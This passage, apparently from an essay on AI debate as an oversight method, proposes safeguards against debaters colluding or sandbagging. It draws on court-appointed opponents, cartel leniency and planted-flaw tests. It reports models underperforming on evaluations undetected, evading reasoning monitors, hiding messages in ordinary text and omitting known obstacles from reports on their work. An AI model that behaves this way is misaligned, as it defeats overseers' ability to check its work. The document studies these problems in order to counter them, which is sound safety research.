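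The proposal is conceptual, and the evidence for it comes mostly from pricing. In a simulation by Chica and others, simple learning programs set prices on competing platforms and reliably learned to keep them high. When the researchers penalised any program that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and under large penalties it almost vanished. This penalty relied on comparing each price with an average. An objection that a debater never makes leaves nothing to measure, so penalties can't do much in debate until someone finds a way to detect omissions.

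Leniency gives each colluder a reason to confess first. In a European case against truck makers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In Banerjee's design for pricing programs, the regulator guarantees the income of the first program to cut its price if the others retaliate with their own cuts. Every program then has an incentive to cut first, and in theory the regulator never has to pay. A developer could similarly reward a debater for disclosing an opponent's offer to keep quiet. But this wouldn't help if two models avoid the same objection without any offer, because neither would have anything to disclose.

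Debate also has several features that Idowu and colleagues list as making collusion easier. A small group meets repeatedly, each member can see what the others do, and outsiders have difficulty checking on the group. A debater can read everything its opponent tells the judge, whereas members of a price-fixing cartel may have to work out whether a partner is cheating.

### Appointment and reward

The Supreme Court itself chooses the appointed lawyer, because parties who agree have no reason to find a good opponent. In AI debate, whoever relies on the verdict could likewise choose the opposing model, assign its side and write its instructions. Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar separation, in which the team that trains agents to perform well does not also decide what counts as a sign of collusion.

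Appointing an opponent deals with the missing objector, which is the easiest of the three failures to fix for AI. Software is easy to duplicate, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, so a developer can supply an opponent for every question. The comparison with the Court is weaker on who supplies the candidates. The justices pick from lawyers whom neither party trained, but an AI judge may have to pick from models made by the company that made the first debater, and that company may have trained the judge too. The justices also often know how able a lawyer is, while a weak judge would have to rely on test scores, and models can underperform on tests.

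Rewarding debaters for winning is meant to prevent sandbagging, and it also makes it harder for them to trust any pact they make with each other. AI developers have an advantage over courts here, because training changes how a debater behaves, whereas a bonus can only persuade a lawyer to try harder. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training largely overcame instructions to mislead the judge, but it also taught critics to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers who use this safeguard therefore need others too, such as word limits and checks on quotations.

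Holland and colleagues show that a reward for winning also doesn't stop a debater from slanting the case by choosing which true arguments to make. Lawyers can do this too, but a judge who hears many lawyers gets used to different ways of framing a case, while one who hears thousands of debates between copies of one model may get used to a single slant.

### Access to the record

The amici in the surveillance court could not object to omissions if the missing facts were in FBI files they had never seen. An AI critic has the same problem if it sees only its opponent's finished argument. Full access would give the critic the sources its opponent consulted, the results of any programs it ran and the drafts it discarded. This would mainly help a critic that is willing to object but lacks material, though it would also make sandbagging a little harder to excuse, because the critic could not say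 it hadn't seen the evidence.

Inspecting records is easier with AI than with people, since developers can automatically record every message and action. But competition authorities have learned to limit what rivals can see of each other. The European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing future price rises because they could use the announcements to signal to one another. Sealed bids also make collusion harder, because a bidder can break an agreement without the others noticing in time to retaliate. If AI debaters could read each other's private drafts, each could check that the other was keeping an agreement to collude.

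One compromise is to give the critic all the evidence but not its opponent's private reasoning, and let only the judge or an auditor see both. The critic could also submit its first objections before the two exchange any messages. This would not stop all signalling, because language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, according to research that Idowu and colleagues cite. Auditors can't fully trust a model's written reasoning either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

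### Concessions and their review

A defender of the bond who has no reasonable argument for a marriage's validity may leave the decision to the court. An AI critic could have a similar right if it had to disclose when it was using it. For each main claim, it would record an objection, a concession or a statement that it could not check the claim. Recording concessions would help expose sandbagging, because someone could later test a concession and find it false, which is impossible if the critic says nothing. Allowing concessions would also spare the judge weak objections.

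A lawyer who presses hopeless points may lose the judge's respect, but an AI debater has no such reputation to protect, and a zero-sum reward discourages it from conceding. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and critic shared a total reward of 1, and a critic that conceded could get none of it. A developer could give the critic 0.3 for conceding. But if the solver still received 1, their total would rise to 1.3, and together they would gain by agreeing on everything, true or false. Rewarding a concession only after an independent check confirms it would remove much of that incentive.

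Such checks would resemble the Church's old rule that the defender had to appeal every annulment, even one both spouses accepted. They address collusion as well as sandbagging, because the debaters' agreement no longer settles the matter. In some theoretical versions of debate, agreement does settle it. In the version Holland and colleagues analyse, Alice reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and Bob can stop her and dispute a step. The judge then tests only that step. If Bob never stops her, the judge accepts the final result without testing any step. This limits the judge's work, but it also lets Bob collude with Alice by staying silent.

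In Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method, the judge verifies what the two models agree on instead of picking a winner. This works only if the judge can verify it.

Checking a random sample of a critic's concessions would take less work than reviewing all of them. If a critic makes 1,000 concessions, of which 20 are false, and a reliable reviewer examines a random tenth of them, the chance of catching at least one false concession is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Random checks therefore protect well against a critic that habitually holds back, but they would miss a single important omission nine times out of ten.

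The reviewer should not be another copy of the critic, since a copy might concede the same points. Buhl and colleagues propose debating an AI agent's research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If the same model argues each time and always withholds the same objection, repeating the debate will not reveal it. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgments more dependably than it improved the judgments of weaker models, so a weaker AI is not an obvious choice of judge either. They also found that judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, so human reviewers with limited time could start with the verdicts the judge was least sure of.

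### Rotation and outside interveners

Regulators often move staff between posts, because people who oversee one industry for years may adopt its outlook. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions, the partners each model meets and their overseers. Rotation hinders collusion that depends on familiarity, such as a pact in which two debaters take turns keeping quiet. Erasing the debaters' memory between debates would be even easier, since neither could then tell whose turn it was to keep quiet.

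When a church court replaces a defender, it gets a different person, but a fresh copy of a model has the same habits as the last one. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Rotating debaters can also undermine penalties, because a bad record deters only if it follows the offender. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could clear a model's record by altering the model by 1% and releasing it under a new name.

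The King's Proctor could intervene after a provisional divorce decree and before the final one, even if neither spouse wanted him to. A third model could have a similar right to intervene after a provisional verdict and before anyone acts on it. It would have no share in the debaters' reward and would earn its own by finding something that both had left out. This directly addresses collusion, because the two debaters can't agree to keep the third model out.

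The Proctor depended on tips, but an AI intervener could read every transcript and look for an objection that a model raises in most debates but never in debates of a certain kind. Idowu and colleagues suggest such observers, with a bounty for each confirmed report. They also note that agents might abuse the scheme by falsely accusing rivals or by taking turns to collude and report each other. Someone would have to check the reports, and the burden of many false ones could outweigh the benefit of the true ones.

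An intervener with strong powers is worth having only if the debaters are untrustworthy often enough to justify the intervener's own errors. A model by Bergemann and colleagues supports this. In it, a weak monitor with a small bias of its own oversees a stronger AI whose bias the human doesn't know. The correct answer is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the monitor prefers an answer 0.1 too high, and the AI is either unbiased or prefers one 0.3 too high. If the chance that the AI is biased is below about 9%, the human does best with a monitor that can only approve or reject. If the chance is above about 12%, the monitor should set the AI's rewards, even though it will replace the AI's bias with its own smaller one. Between those figures, the monitor should limit which answers the AI may give.

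### Copies and models of different origin

The human offices rely on people with separate interests and reputations. A bad brief can embarrass an appointed lawyer, and the lawyer on the other side has a different client and career. Two copies of a model have no such differences except those the reward creates. If the copies fail, that may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't give them opposing interests.

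The linked rewards that Bergemann and colleagues propose rely on two agents having opposite biases, which the designer learns about from the gap between their answers. If the right answer to a question is 10, and one agent leans 2 too high and the other 2 too low, they would answer 12 and 8 without the scheme, and the gap is a clue to their biases. Two copies that both lean 2 too high would both answer 12, and the designer couldn't distinguish them by the gap alone from two unbiased agents that both answer 10.

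Another of their schemes, peer scoring, rewards an agent when its report fits what the other agents report. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and others in which training on answers ranked this way recovered most of the accuracy that models lost when trained to deceive. An agent that expects the others to be honest does best by being honest itself. But two copies of a model that give the same false report also fit each other perfectly, so the scheme is less reassuring if they can expect each other to lie in the same way.

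Using models from different developers restores some of the missing separation. Such models are less likely to share a hidden aim or predict each other's choices, and each developer has its own reputation. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and others in which price collusion among language models fell with more agents and more varied algorithms. Carro and colleagues found that mixed panels of AI judges were better at adopting correct answers than panels made up of copies of one model. Both results are encouraging but indirect, because neither is about debaters.

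Different developers may still train on much of the same text, so their models may overlook the same objections. An experimenter can measure this by planting 100 errors and asking both models to find them. If each model misses 20 and the misses are unrelated, both should miss about four of the same errors. If they miss 15 of the same errors, the second model has caught only five that the first missed, so using a model from another developer adds little protection.

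Using another developer's model also poses practical problems. The model may be too weak to find a strong debater's mistakes, and a company may refuse to show its unpublished work to a competitor's system. Occasional checks by an outside model are probably easier to arrange than training against one.

### A test with planted flaws

Planted errors can also show whether a contrarian reports all the errors it is able to find. Suppose an experimenter plants 50 errors in a set of arguments and has the contrarian attack the arguments in debate. It reports 30 of the errors. The same model is then given a second set, with 50 errors of the same kinds, and asked to list every flaw. This time it reports 45, which raises the rate from 60% to 90%.

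The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.9 × 0.1/50) ≈ 0.081,

or 8.1 points. The gap is about 3.7 times that, so it is unlikely to be chance.

This doesn't prove that the model was holding back. The errors in the first set may have been harder to find. To check this, the experimenter can divide the errors between the sets at random, then repeat the test with the sets swapped. Repeating the test is easier with a model than with a person, because a fresh copy won't remember the errors. A word limit in the debate may also have forced the model to choose among the errors, which the experimenter can address by using the same limit for both tasks. Or the model may have left out small points because it expected the judge to find them tiresome. This is harder to rule out, though the experimenter could tell the model that the judge will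 reward every genuine flaw.

Changing the opponent would help to separate collusion from sandbagging. If the model reports 30 errors when it faces a copy of itself but 44 when it faces another developer's model, whether it reports an error seems to depend on who benefits. If it reports about 30 against both, either it is withholding errors regardless of the opponent or the format is hindering it. The experimenter also needs some arguments without planted errors to count false alarms, because otherwise a critic that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score.

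A model that selectively withholds errors could still pass. If it reports 42 errors in debate and 45 when asked openly, the six-point gap is smaller than its standard error, but the three missing errors may be the most serious. A larger test and a separate count of serious errors would help.

The test also misses a model that holds back in both conditions. A model that could find 45 errors but reports 30 each time shows no gap. Because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, the number of genuine errors it reports is only a minimum for what it can find. The experimenter could give the same errors to other models, or briefly train this one on examples, which restored hidden skills in experiments by Jang and colleagues. Bergemann and colleagues find that when the more capable models are also the more biased ones, asking models to reveal their abilities is useless, and the designer can do no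 better than give them all the same limited permissions.

Developers already have reason to worry about this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in the online discussion *GPT-6 Astra*, describes tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. This is evidence that the model can do so when pushed, but it doesn't show whether the model would do so without that pressure.

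Models may also recognise tests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and a contrarian is supposed to expose similar omissions. A debater that could recognise planted errors might report all of them, withhold errors that were not planted, and still score very well. Errors that experts found in real papers after publication would be harder to recognise as a test than errors written for one, provided the model had not seen the corrections in training.

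Buhl and colleagues hope for methods that find circumstances in which a model would answer differently. Such methods could reveal that a model is holding back, without anyone planting an error, but the researchers don't yet have a reliable one.

### Planted flaws in moral arguments

Some parts of a moral argument can be wrong whichever side a person takes. For example, suppose a woman has promised a friend not to tell anyone where he is staying, although the law requires her to tell the police. One debater argues that she should keep her promise, and the contrarian has to attack that argument.

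The experimenter could plant a false factual premise, such as a claim, contradicted by the case file, that the law exempts close friends. The experimenter could also make the argument inconsistent, for instance by having it start from the premise that promises bind whatever the consequences, then later excuse another broken promise because keeping it would have caused harm. Or the experimenter could leave out a consideration, such as the fact that the friend had since released her from the promise.

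A suppressed consideration needs the most care, because somebody has to decide that it is relevant. The experimenter could consult people who favor keeping the promise and people who favor obeying the law, then use only considerations that both groups call important. Both groups can agree that the friend's release matters even if they disagree about whether to keep the promise.

A disputed value judgement can't serve as a planted flaw. If the argument includes the claim that loyalty to a friend outweighs the law, a contrarian may not challenge it because it finds the claim reasonable or has a stronger objection. A test that counted this as a failure would measure whether the model shares the experimenter's values. A conclusion that most people reject is unsuitable for the same reason.

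A contrarian might report every planted flaw and still withhold the best argument for telling the police, because that argument doesn't have to expose a mistake in the other side's case. The experimenter could give the contrarian several arguments for its assigned side, including one that people on both sides had rated the strongest, and see whether it uses that one. Repeatedly choosing weaker ones would be a reason for suspicion. But this test works only for arguments that people already know, and a debater more capable than its judge may withhold one that nobody else has thought of.
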